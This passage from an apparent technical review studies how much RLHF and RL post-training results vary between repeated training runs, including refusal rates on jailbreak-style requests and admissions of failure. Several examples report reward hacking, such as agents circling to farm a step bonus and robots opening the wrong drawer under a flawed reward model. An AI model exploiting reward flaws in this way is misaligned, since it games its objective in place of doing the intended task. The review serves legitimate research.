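| Same change | Correct clicks, operating-system tasks | 3.1 | Range 0.4 |
| Bonus for decisions that depend on the reasoning | Dependence on reasoning | 5.6 | SD 2.4–9.1 |

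The first three rows come from Zheng and colleagues, the next two from Li Chen and colleagues, and the last from *Why2Speak*. Li Chen and colleagues repeated only the runs that started from the earlier checkpoint, so the spread for runs from the later checkpoint is unknown.

Whether the seed or the recipe matters more depends on the measure, even within one set of policies. Changing the tests had no visible effect on how many problems were solved but a large effect on how programs failed. For the clicking policies, raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0 to 0.01 changed the earlier checkpoint's advantage on professional software by less than one point, which is not clearly more than the seeds did. The bonus in *Why2Speak* had an average effect of 5.6 points with a standard error of 5.4, so six runs were not enough to tell whether it did anything.

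### Why so few studies separate the sources

The simplest way to rerun a pipeline is to change a single seed and start again. Even within reinforcement learning, that seed can control several random processes, as it did for the clicking policies. To separate the sources of variation, a researcher has to give every stage its own seed and record which reward model each policy used.

Developers who download a public reward model usually get a single checkpoint. To train versions with other seeds, they would need its training data and exact recipe. Unusually, Huang and colleagues released four reward models per size, so a follow-up study could skip the first two stages.

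Training a few more reward models takes relatively little compute. In Huang and colleagues' pipeline, a reward model goes through the preference pairs only once, while PPO generates a million responses and makes four passes over each batch of them. Training the policies takes most of the compute, and separating the sources requires several policies for every reward model.

*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training run of a 3-billion-parameter model that learns to use a search engine took about 11.9 hours on eight GPUs. Nine such runs, enough to train three policies with each of three reward models, would take about 860 GPU-hours. One of Zheng and colleagues' 32B runs took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, or 11,264 GPU-hours. Nine runs of that size would take roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, and thirty, the number that gave a usefully narrow interval in the earlier worked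 example, would take about 340,000.

Cost can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues trained nine 32B policies, with three seeds for each of three rewards. The same number of runs could have compared three reward models that differed only in their seed. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the three rewards different to study the effect of stricter tests.

Most studies that repeat training do so to compare methods, so variation between runs is a nuisance. Using the same reward model for every method is good practice in these studies because it removes one source of noise from the comparison. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses a careful version of this approach. It trains every method with five seeds, computes the difference from the baseline on the same prompts within each seed, and bases the standard error on the spread of those five differences.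 This standard error shows how reliable the comparison is, but the design was not meant to show why the seeds differ.

Other comparisons have less replication. Ma and colleagues took many of their baseline results from the original papers, which saves computation but doesn't show how much those results would change with retraining. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained seven versions of its method three times each and planned six comparisons with a margin of 3 percentage points. The policy's output format collapsed in one of the 21 runs, and with that run excluded, all six comparisons were inconclusive.

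Most of the 2026 reruns discussed here use rewards from fixed programs rather than learned reward models, so the question of how much variation comes from the reward model doesn't arise. The question also changes with direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the policy itself implies a score for each response. A new DPO seed changes the implied reward and the policy together, so there are no separate stages to compare. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same preference pairs, in the same order, as their reward models. The DPO models ranked held-out pairs less accurately than the reward models at all three sizes and with all four seeds.

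### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher compares two recipes and trains $n$ policies with each. If the standard deviation between runs is σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To detect a true difference Δ reliably, that standard error has to be small compared with Δ. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

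Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient). Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book cited earlier under its subtitle *What Broke & Why*, works through an example with a standard deviation of 0.05, or 5 percentage points:

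| True difference | Seeds per recipe |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

With three seeds per recipe, the chance of detecting a true 5-point difference would be at most about 23%.

The standard deviation of 5 points comes from Verma's own runs with verifiable rewards, and the number of seeds needed depends heavily on it. Detecting a 2-point difference would take four seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, as for problems solved by the 7B programming models, but 43 with 3.3 points, as for wrong answers and crashes at 32B. A study that is large enough for one measure can therefore be much too small for another measure of the same policies. Verma also found that a version of one setup with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation, which reduced the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7.

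The calculation is standard in reinforcement learning outside language models. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applies it to two algorithms that control a simulated running robot. Over five seeds each, the algorithms averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant in a t-test (p = 0.1), but a bootstrap interval, based on resampling the ten results, excluded zero. By the formula, the comparison needs about 12 seeds per algorithm.

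Pilot runs give only a rough estimate of σ. *What Outcome RL Buys* used the variance between two control runs to conclude that it could not detect effects smaller than about 3 points. That is better than ignoring variation between runs, but with two runs the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

For RLHF, the formula also assumes that every run is a new draw of everything that varies, including the reward model. Suppose a developer wants to compare two preference datasets, trains one reward model on each and then trains $n$ policies on each reward model. The variance of the difference between the averages is

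$$2\sigma_R^2 + \frac{2(\sigma_P^2+\sigma_{RP}^2)}{n}.$$

Training more policies on each reward model reduces only the second term. If the total standard deviation is 5 points and the reward model's share is 65%, as in the invented example with nine policies, the first term alone gives a standard error of 5.7 points. Even with a thousand policies per reward model, the developer would be unable to detect a 5-point difference between the datasets. With a new reward model for every policy, 16 runs per dataset would be enough to detect it.

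## Experiments that vary the reward and the policy seed separately

No published study of a language model appears to have crossed or nested reward-model seeds with policy seeds and reported how much of the variance comes from each. Coste and colleagues may have trained a suitable set of policies, but they averaged the results over their reward models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* reports a single variance across all its policies. Razin and colleagues combined several public reward models with several starting language models and ran each combination three times, but the reward models came from different recipes, so they differ by much more than chance.

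The closest complete designs come from outside RLHF. Their rewards are short programs, small networks that score simulated movements, or a fixed grader, and most of the policies start from random weights. These experiments can't provide an estimate of the reward model's share in RLHF, but they show when the reward matters more than the policy seed and when it matters less.

### Five reward functions crossed with five policy seeds

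Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward functions in Python from task descriptions, then used PPO to train agents on them. For each of four tasks, they trained an agent with each of the 25 combinations of five reward functions and five policy seeds.

In DoorKey-8×8, an agent in a small grid world has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a harder grid world built around a corridor. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The outcome was the success rate in the grid worlds and the reward over the last 100 episodes in Reacher and Hopper. The table gives each source's share of the variance, with 95% intervals in brackets.

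| Task | Reward function | Policy seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100%) | 0% (0–13%) | 4% (0–26%) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90%) | 0% (0–51%) | 50% (6–94%) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70%) | 23% (0–100%) | 57% (0–86%) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63%) | 30% (0–81%) | 63% (13–93%) |

Only the DoorKey interval excludes a reward share of zero. It also lies just above the entire interval for Hopper, so the data support a difference between those two but don't establish an order for all four tasks.

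The DoorKey result reflects large differences between reward functions. When every run had a new function and a new policy seed, success averaged 58% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is close to the maximum for a percentage, so most agents either mastered the task or failed it. One function gave a small bonus for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect it and succeeded only about 5% of the time. A new policy seed is unlikely to fix that. Ten agents trained on one hand-written function all reached 100%, so the seed hardly mattered with a good function either.

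On KeyCorridor, the policy seed had no consistent effect, but the residual made up half of the variance. Evaluation noise accounts for at most about 2% of the variance, since it gives a success rate over 100 episodes a standard deviation of at most 5 points, while runs with new reward functions and seeds had a standard deviation of 37 points. The rest of the residual is probably interaction between the reward function and the policy seed, which could well be large in RLHF too.

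The Hopper result agrees with a simpler comparison. The final returns of ten agents trained on the simulator's default reward had a standard deviation of 104, compared with 101 for ten agents that each trained on a different model-written reward function. Changing the reward therefore added no visible spread.

### How a share came to 440%

Wang and colleagues also varied one source at a time. They trained ten policy seeds on a single reward function and one policy seed on each of ten reward functions, then divided each set's variance by the total variance. The policy seed's variance was 276% and 440% of the total on the two robot tasks in the grid.

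Interaction between the reward and the policy seed can make their separate shares add up to more than 100%, but it can't explain a single share of 440%. By the law of total variance, the variance with the reward fixed, averaged over rewards, never exceeds the total variance. Either the reward function that was held fixed gave unusually variable results, or the estimates were very noisy. Noise alone could explain much of the excess. With each variance estimated from ten runs and normally distributed results, a ratio anywhere from 25% to 400% would be unremarkable even if the true ratio were 100%.

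In the crossed grid, the policy seed and the residual together account for 81% of the variance on Reacher and 93% on Hopper. The one-at-a-time runs were therefore right that most of the variance on these tasks remains when the reward function is fixed, but their percentages cannot be read as shares of the total variance.

Another of their tests shows what can happen when the reward and the seed change together. In the full method, the language model revises its function after short trial runs, and a threshold determines when it is warned that learning has stalled. The trial runs were too short to trigger this warning, so the threshold had no effect. Even so, average success on KeyCorridor was 100%, 53% and 69% at three values of the threshold, with up to five seeds each. Someone who didn't know the threshold was inactive might have mistaken these differences for a large effect of changing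 it.

Wang and colleagues explicitly make no claim about RLHF or rewards learned from human preferences. Their rewards are written in code, and two such programs can differ as much as a working program and a buggy one, whereas reward models from ordinary reruns agree on most pairs of responses. RLHF policies also start from a competent model and are penalized for moving away from it. The 96% on DoorKey therefore doesn't estimate the reward model's share of the difference between RLHF runs, but the interaction on KeyCorridor is a good reason to use a crossed or nested design in RLHF too.

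### Learned rewards with several new policies each

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) uses rewards learned from preferences, so it is closer to RLHF. Its main task is HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot has to run forward. A program, rather than a human annotator, compares short clips of the robot's movement. A network learns a reward from 2,000 of these comparisons, while an agent trains on that reward and produces the next clips.

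They then froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five agents on each learned reward, giving a nested design with 50 policies. But the published curves show only means and 90% confidence bands, and the appendix doesn't separate the spread among agents trained on the same reward from the spread between rewards.

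Separating the effects of the reward and the policy seed would require only the final returns of the 50 agents, with no further training. If the reward's estimated share were 50%, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 80%, assuming normally distributed effects. This share would cover differences between reward models in the broad sense, including differences in their data, because each repetition of reward learning also collected its own clips and comparisons.

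The average returns do show that a learned reward can work for one policy and fail for another. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons then showed mostly good running, so the reward network learned little about the clumsy movements of an agent starting to train. This problem is less likely in an ordinary RLHF rerun, because the new policy starts from the SFT model, which in the standard procedure also wrote the responses that annotators compared. The problem could arise if a developer trained a reward model on a finished policy's responses and then used it to train a new policy from the SFT model.

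Their second task removes chance from policy training. A 20 × 20 grid has two rooms with a narrow gap between them, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, and a small bonus for randomness makes that policy unique. Every difference between the final policies therefore comes from the learned rewards, so the reward's share is 100% by construction.

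Across 20 seeds, some of the exact policies did much better than the agents that had trained during reward learning, while almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The original agents had rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons provided little information about its reward, and some reward networks scored parts of it higher than anything in the inner room. Averaging five networks removed these failures.

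An exact solver finds every state with a mistakenly high score, even those an ordinary agent would rarely reach. In RLHF, the reward model scores only the responses the policy samples, and the KL penalty discourages unusual ones. Differences between reward models should therefore affect behaviour less in RLHF than with an exact solver, at least until the policy has moved far from its starting point.

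Two rewards can also disagree widely without any effect on behaviour. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network to predict the reward in a grid world where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block. The network apparently learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which normally happens because the agent is standing on the block. In a new version with two goal blocks, one always remained visible, so the network output about 0 at a goal and slightly less elsewhere. Agents trained on these outputs still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the correct reward, presumably because reaching a goal still scored highest. A study that compared only the outputs of the two rewards would have greatly overestimated the difference between the policies.

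### New policies on a fixed reward

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) directly tested whether a learned reward still works with a new policy seed. Their method starts from a flawed human-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction. An example of a flawed reward is average highway speed, which can lead self-driving cars to block the on-ramp so that nobody else can join.

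After the repair, they trained new policies with new seeds on three tasks: controlling traffic, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic and giving insulin to a simulated patient. With the original number of training steps, performance was again nearly optimal on all three. With more steps, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policies eventually got worse. So on the insulin task, training length, a hyperparameter, appeared to matter more than the policy seed.

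These results are averages over three seeds, so they don't give a variance for either source. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared methods using nine seeds, but each seed controlled the entire procedure, including the reward's initial weights, the behaviour sampled for comparison and the preference labels, so the comparison measures only the total variance. In several settings the results were also heavy-tailed or fell into two clusters, which would make any variance hard to interpret.

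When a reward has a clear flaw, policies with different seeds can all learn to exploit it. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images and often gives a high score when the robot opens the wrong drawer. In all five runs, the robot opened the middle drawer more often after fine-tuning, but it also failed more often by opening the wrong one. Wrong-drawer failures rose by an average of 10.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in five runs with a simulator signal that tracks only the requested task.

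Three more runs with each reward confirmed the difference (p = 0.0002). That is about the smallest p-value an exact permutation test can give with eight runs per reward, so the two groups of policies can have overlapped very little, if at all.

This is strong evidence that the choice of reward changed the behaviour, but it doesn't imply that reward-model seeds account for a large share of the difference between runs. Policies trained on RoboReward-8B, a different learned reward model, had an 11.6-point rise in wrong-drawer failures. The two learned reward models had almost the same effect on this behaviour, and both differed greatly from the simulator signal. If retraining Robometer with a new seed reproduced its flaw, the flaw would add nothing to the variance between runs.

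The same flaw can also have opposite effects in slightly different situations. The optimal-policy formula implies that weak optimisation makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a robot that had to stack one of two cubes. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would increase wrong-cube stacks in only one of three cube arrangements. Training raised the rate of these stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. A reward model's effect on an RLHF policy may similarly depend on what the SFT model would otherwise have written.

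### Training data crossed with training seeds

Sahu and Pandey trained the largest model among these designs, a 35-billion-parameter agent that reads screenshots, using a grid of three data batches and eight training seeds. Each batch consists of the agent's own attempts, which a fixed Claude model judged and for which it supplied the correct actions. The grid separates the effect of the data from that of the seed, but it can't isolate the effect of the reward because no reward model varied.

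They estimated that the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance on each of three tasks. That figure, like the 48% for the data batch on the job-site task, counts variation between test screenshots as part of the total. Leaving it out gives shares that are easier to compare with the others:

| Task | Data batch | Training seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing an order | 21% | 10% | 69% |
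| Click the right form field | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| Click a filter on a job site | 52% | 11% | 37% |

Repeated runs could still differ widely despite the small seed shares. When Sahu and Pandey trained one configuration twice on the job-site task, the success rates were 5% and 86%.

Repeating seeds on the same data can also miss the batch effect. Five earlier runs on the job-site task, with other data, averaged 53%, while the 24 runs in the grid averaged 29%. Sahu and Pandey attribute the gap to the different batches. More seeds on the original data would have given a more precise average for that data, but not for the task across batches.

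Subsampling one batch halved the standard deviation on this task and missed the worst failures. With fresh batches, 3 of 10 runs had a success rate below 10%, compared with none of the 24 runs on subsamples. Reward-model studies could have the same weakness. For instance, Gleave and Irving trained each reward model on about half of one preference dataset, and the models might have differed more if each had been trained on newly collected comparisons.

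In RLHF, the nearest equivalents of a new batch are a new sample of preference pairs and a new set of prompts. An ordinary rerun changes neither, so the 48% is relevant mainly when a second laboratory repeats the procedure with its own annotators.

### What makes the reward's share larger

The reward's share of the variance depends on how much the rewards differ. Wang and colleagues repeated the DoorKey task with a complete description of the programming interface and three different language models writing the reward functions. Every run again had its own function and policy seed. The standard deviation of the success rate was 42 points with functions written by Haiku 4.5, 28 points with Opus 5's, and 1.6 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which almost always worked. The reward functions had produced nearly all the variance, but with the same task and training algorithm, their contribution almost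 disappeared once they were reliably good.

Reward models may differ more on some kinds of prompts than on others. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* trained ten reward models under identical conditions and measured the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response. The variance of this gap across the ten models averaged 2.37 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning. It is doubtful that these figures reflect fully trained reward models, but if they do, a new reward model seed would affect how a policy converses far more than whether its solutions are correct.

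The length of training also matters. On Hopper, agents trained on the default reward earned 453 on average after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600, so they were still improving quickly when the shorter runs ended. In theory, the policy seed can affect the result most when training is unfinished, and Hopper had the smallest reward share in the grid. Developers usually stop RLHF early too, and an ordinary rerun produces similar reward models. Together, these suggest that the reward share in RLHF is much lower than on DoorKey, though over-optimisation could raise it by pushing policies towards responses on which the reward models disagree.

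Results also depend heavily on how often the starting policy already does what the reward favours. Before training, Sahu and Pandey's agent chose the correct click on the job site in only 1.4% of samples, and training then succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A different agent with 7 billion parameters learned the same click reliably, with success rates of 71–100%. On the ordering task, before training, the first agent never chose to stop. Training with the reward alone left its rate of stopping at 0% for all three seeds, whereas training it to imitate the corrected action raised the rate to 100%.

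This suggests that in RLHF, the reward model will account for more of the difference between runs in common habits, such as long answers and lists, because every run samples them often enough for the policy to learn how its reward model scores them. With some policy seeds, a run may never sample a rare kind of unsafe reply, so the reward model would never score it.

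## Differences in safety behaviour between repeated runs

Researchers have repeated training to measure how much refusals, harmful answers, admissions of failure and expressed opinions vary by chance. None of the studies below involved retraining a separate reward model, but they show how much a safety result can change because of chance in other stages.

### Refusals in 150 models

The largest study is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether models pretrained separately on the same data, then given the same safety training, refuse the same harmful requests. The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection with three 1-billion-parameter models for each of 25 data recipes, where a recipe is a pretraining corpus with its filtering and mixing rules. The three models differ in their pretraining seed, which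 sets the initial weights and the data order.

Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 base models twice, producing 150 models. The post-training seed changed only the order of the training examples. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 harmful requests phrased to get past refusals, and used an automatic classifier to identify the refusals. A model's refusal profile is its list of refusal rates, one per request. The correlations below compare the profiles of two models and are corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per request.

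| What the two models share | Average correlation of refusal profiles |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. For the main recipe, the gap between the first two rows was 0.171 at 1 billion parameters and slightly larger at 150 and 300 million. The gap hardly changed when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data. Two of them also labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the classifier's labels on the same responses.

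For the average refusal rate over all requests, by contrast, the data recipe explains 49% of the variance between models, the base model within a data recipe 32%, and the post-training seed 19%. Among models with the same data recipe, the base model therefore accounts for 63% of the variance (32/51) and the post-training seed for 37%. If the effects are normally distributed, a nested design of this size gives a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 76% for the base model's share.

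The average refusal rates of models with the same data recipe have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. The 63:37 variance split implies standard deviations of about 2.7 points from the base model and 2.1 from the post-training seed. Evaluation noise contributes almost nothing because each average covers about 64,000 responses. However, the classifier misses many refusals. The average refusal rate is 47% by its labels but 72% after a correction based on human labels. If the classifier errs equally on all models, the true spread is only about half as large.

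Chang and colleagues post-trained their models with supervised fine-tuning, which included the safety data, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO). They left out the later reinforcement-learning stages of the procedure they followed. They trained no separate reward model, so their results do not directly bound the effect of changing the reward-model seed. An ordinary RLHF rerun also keeps the same base model, which removes the larger of the two sources of variation.

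### Why averages and profiles give different answers

Suppose the refusal rate of model $m$ on request $x$ is

$$q_{mx} = \mu + a_m + h_x + u_{mx}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_m$ raises or lowers a model's refusal rate equally on every request, $h_x$ describes how readily all models refuse a request, and $u_{mx}$ is specific to one model and one request. Averaging over thousands of requests keeps $a_m$, while the $u_{mx}$ terms mostly cancel if they are independent. The correlation between two profiles does not depend on $a_m$, because $a_m$ adds the same constant to a whole profile, but $u_{mx}$ lowers the correlation.

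The profiles' variance shares can also be estimated from the three correlations, assuming that profiles vary equally across requests in every model. On that assumption, 77.9% of the variance is common to all models, while the data recipe accounts for 3.2%, the pretraining run for 17.3% and the post-training seed for 1.6%. Leaving out the common part makes the figures comparable with the shares for the average rate.

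| Source | Share of variance in the average refusal rate | Share of variance in refusal profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 14% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 78% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 7% |

Within one data recipe, the pretraining run accounts for 63% of the variance in the average but about 92% of the variance in the profiles.

If refusal rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across requests, a new pretraining run would change the rate for a single request by about 12 points, and a new post-training seed would change it by about 4. Independent changes across the 3,212 requests would move the average refusal rate by only 0.2 and 0.07 points, respectively. The average actually moves by 2.7 and 2.1 points, so both sources also shift many requests in the same direction. The post-training seed changes the profile little, but much of that change is in how often the model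 refuses overall.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues observed this shift directly by running DPO from a single supervised model with three different seeds. The profiles correlated at 0.981 to 0.989, but the refusal rate differed by up to 7.6 points on one of seven test sets. The first seed gave the highest refusal rate on all seven. When they repeated the training with identical seeds, no rate changed by more than 1.6 points.

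The 7.6-point difference was on harmless requests that look harmful, where the refusal rate ranged from 29.7% to 37.3%. The smallest difference was on a set of plainly harmful requests, where the rate ranged from 88.3% to 91.2%. These two differences are nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.34 and 0.32. Much of the gap between them in percentage points arises because the same shift in log-odds changes a rate more when the rate is closer to 50%. The differences on the other five sets were between 0.13 and 0.25 in log-odds.

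Changing the seed in DPO changes both the policy and the reward it implies, so this experiment partly resembles retraining both the reward model and the policy. It suggests that chance in preference training can shift many refusals in the same direction. However, DPO trains directly on fixed pairs of responses, so the experiment leaves out the randomness from initializing a reward head and from sampling the policy's own responses.

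### Rerunning pretraining with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed. The initial weights and data order were the same, but the GPUs and software versions differed from the original run, and GPU arithmetic is not deterministic. After post-training, models from these three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a base model. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between those two figures.

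In a short test, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed between runs after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. In two further reruns, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order with another run did not detectably increase the correlation.

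So the 0.984 reflects a shared trained model rather than a shared seed number. A laboratory that repeats pretraining should expect a different refusal profile even if it reuses the seed number.

Post-training was much more repeatable. Chang and colleagues retrained twelve of their models with the same seeds and changed only how the GPUs divided the work. The corrected correlation between the original and retrained models was 0.9999, and no model's refusal rate on any test set changed by more than 2.3 points.

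Base models can also differ in ways that appear only after later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of one partly pretrained model on different kinds of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy that ended on safety text and the one that ended on web text had nearly the same refusal rate. Identical DPO training then lowered that rate by 24.0 points in the safety-text copy and 32.2 points in the web-text copy, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.8 across three seeds. The researchers chose the text deliberately, so this gap is not chance variation. But it means similar refusal rates are not enough to establish that two supervised models are interchangeable starting points.

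### Training seeds and sampled replies

Some studies of how safety varies between seeds mix the effect of training with evaluation noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on ordinary instructions, after removing safety-related questions. They trained five versions of each setup with different seeds, gave each version 440 unsafe requests, and scored its harmfulness as the fraction it fulfilled.

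In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds after four passes through the data. Fraser and colleagues sampled these responses at a temperature of 0.7, so the 9-point range includes both evaluation noise and the effect of training. With one response to each of 440 requests, the noise has a standard deviation of at most about 2 points at these rates, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores in five tests of a single model would average up to 4.6 points. The training seed probably contributed to the rest, but this was the largest range among many conditions, so it overstates the typical difference.

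The same caution applies to *Safety for Whom?*, a 2026 study that taught an 8-billion-parameter model when to refuse and compared two seeds for each of three recipes. At matched points in training, the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points, while the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8.0. As with the DPO seeds, refusals of harmless requests varied the most.

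Repeated tests of a finished model show how much variation sampling can cause on its own. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model. The models were not retrained between tests, so none of this variation comes from differences between training runs.

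Temperature accounts for part of the difference. Across the five seeds, 5–12% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 13–24% at temperature 1. Some labels still change at temperature 0 because GPU arithmetic and the judge are slightly inconsistent. For the Llama model, a single response's label matched the majority label over all 20 configurations 92.5% of the time. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, and requests about self-harm were the most stable.

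These changes have much less effect on an average. At the refusal rates Larsen reports, one response to each of 876 requests gives the average a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 points. The changes affect a profile much more. The reliability figures Chang and colleagues give for 20 responses per request imply that two tests of one model with a single response per request would correlate at only about 0.46. The figures of 0.984 and 0.811 would then fall to about 0.45 and 0.37, and most of the apparent disagreement would come from sampling.

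Taking many samples from each model does not replace training more models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies misalignment in models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward, first computed error bars by pooling test scores from several runs. The paper notes in its appendix that pooling can underestimate the variance between runs, and it repeats the comparisons there with one score per run. With only four or five runs per condition, its exact permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.008, however many test samples each run contributed.

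### Value preferences across several training stages

Between-run variance can shrink as well as grow from one stage to the next. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers to opinion-survey questions. Across the eleven datasets they used, the share of answers typical of Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0% to 100%. The agreement score is the share of questions on which a model gives the Democratic majority's answer, out of those on which it agrees with either party's majority.

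The comparison covers five training paths that combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across three seeds, in percentage points, pooled over the eleven datasets.

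| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning reduced the variance by 51–73%. GRPO increased the standard deviation by a factor of about two or more in two of the models and reduced it in the third. Liu and colleagues suggest that sampling during GRPO adds randomness, since the model produces different answers and receives different rewards with different seeds.

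Subtracting one row from another can't isolate the spread due to each stage, because every stage uses the same seed number and a later stage can reduce differences from earlier stages. For DPO, subtraction would give a negative variance.

The eleven datasets also give less precise estimates than eleven independent repetitions would, because in the longer paths all eleven final-stage runs with a given seed start from the same earlier checkpoint.

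### Admissions of failure under a fixed reward

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the policy side alone can produce large differences in safety-relevant behaviour between runs. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles. A program checked the answers, so the reward was the same in every run. They studied whether the model admitted that its attempt had failed, which the reward did not cover.

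In 20 runs with different seeds, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. The proportion of puzzles solved varied less, from 34% to 49%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The model admitted 68% of its failures before reinforcement learning and an average of 63% afterwards. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below it, so large changes in individual runs mostly cancelled out in the average.

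Feng and colleagues also varied smaller sources of chance. With the seed fixed, they changed only how the computer split each training batch, which alters the rounding. Across six configurations, the rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating one configuration gave a bit-for-bit identical result. In another test, they resumed training from the same half-trained model ten times, changing only the later sampling, and the final rates ranged from 11% to 88%. That was the widest range in eight such tests, which had a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

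Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that dividing the work differently among GPUs barely changed refusals after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The studies cover different behaviours and models, but a plausible reason is that only reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, which lets tiny differences grow.

Like the programming and clicking runs, the main runs had no KL penalty. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.04 to failed but well-formed responses, the standard deviation fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points, which cut the variance by 78%. Slower learning explains part of this, since the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points when they were solving as many puzzles as the penalised runs. Penalising every response reduced the spread by a similar amount. In 19 pairs of runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the standard deviation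 from 28 to 9 points.

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, so the runs with a penalty are the better guide to how much variance comes from policy training. If that variance were smaller and the reward model's contribution stayed the same, the reward model's share would be larger. However, the penalty also limits how far differences between reward models can move the policy. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the large spread.

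The measured difference between runs also depends on when testers measure the behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), runs of one model with different seeds began to show misaligned behaviour several hundred reinforcement-learning steps apart, and some did not show it within the fixed length of training. If a seed mainly changes when a behaviour appears, a test at one checkpoint can find a large difference between runs that a later test would not find.

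### The missing experiment with learned reward models

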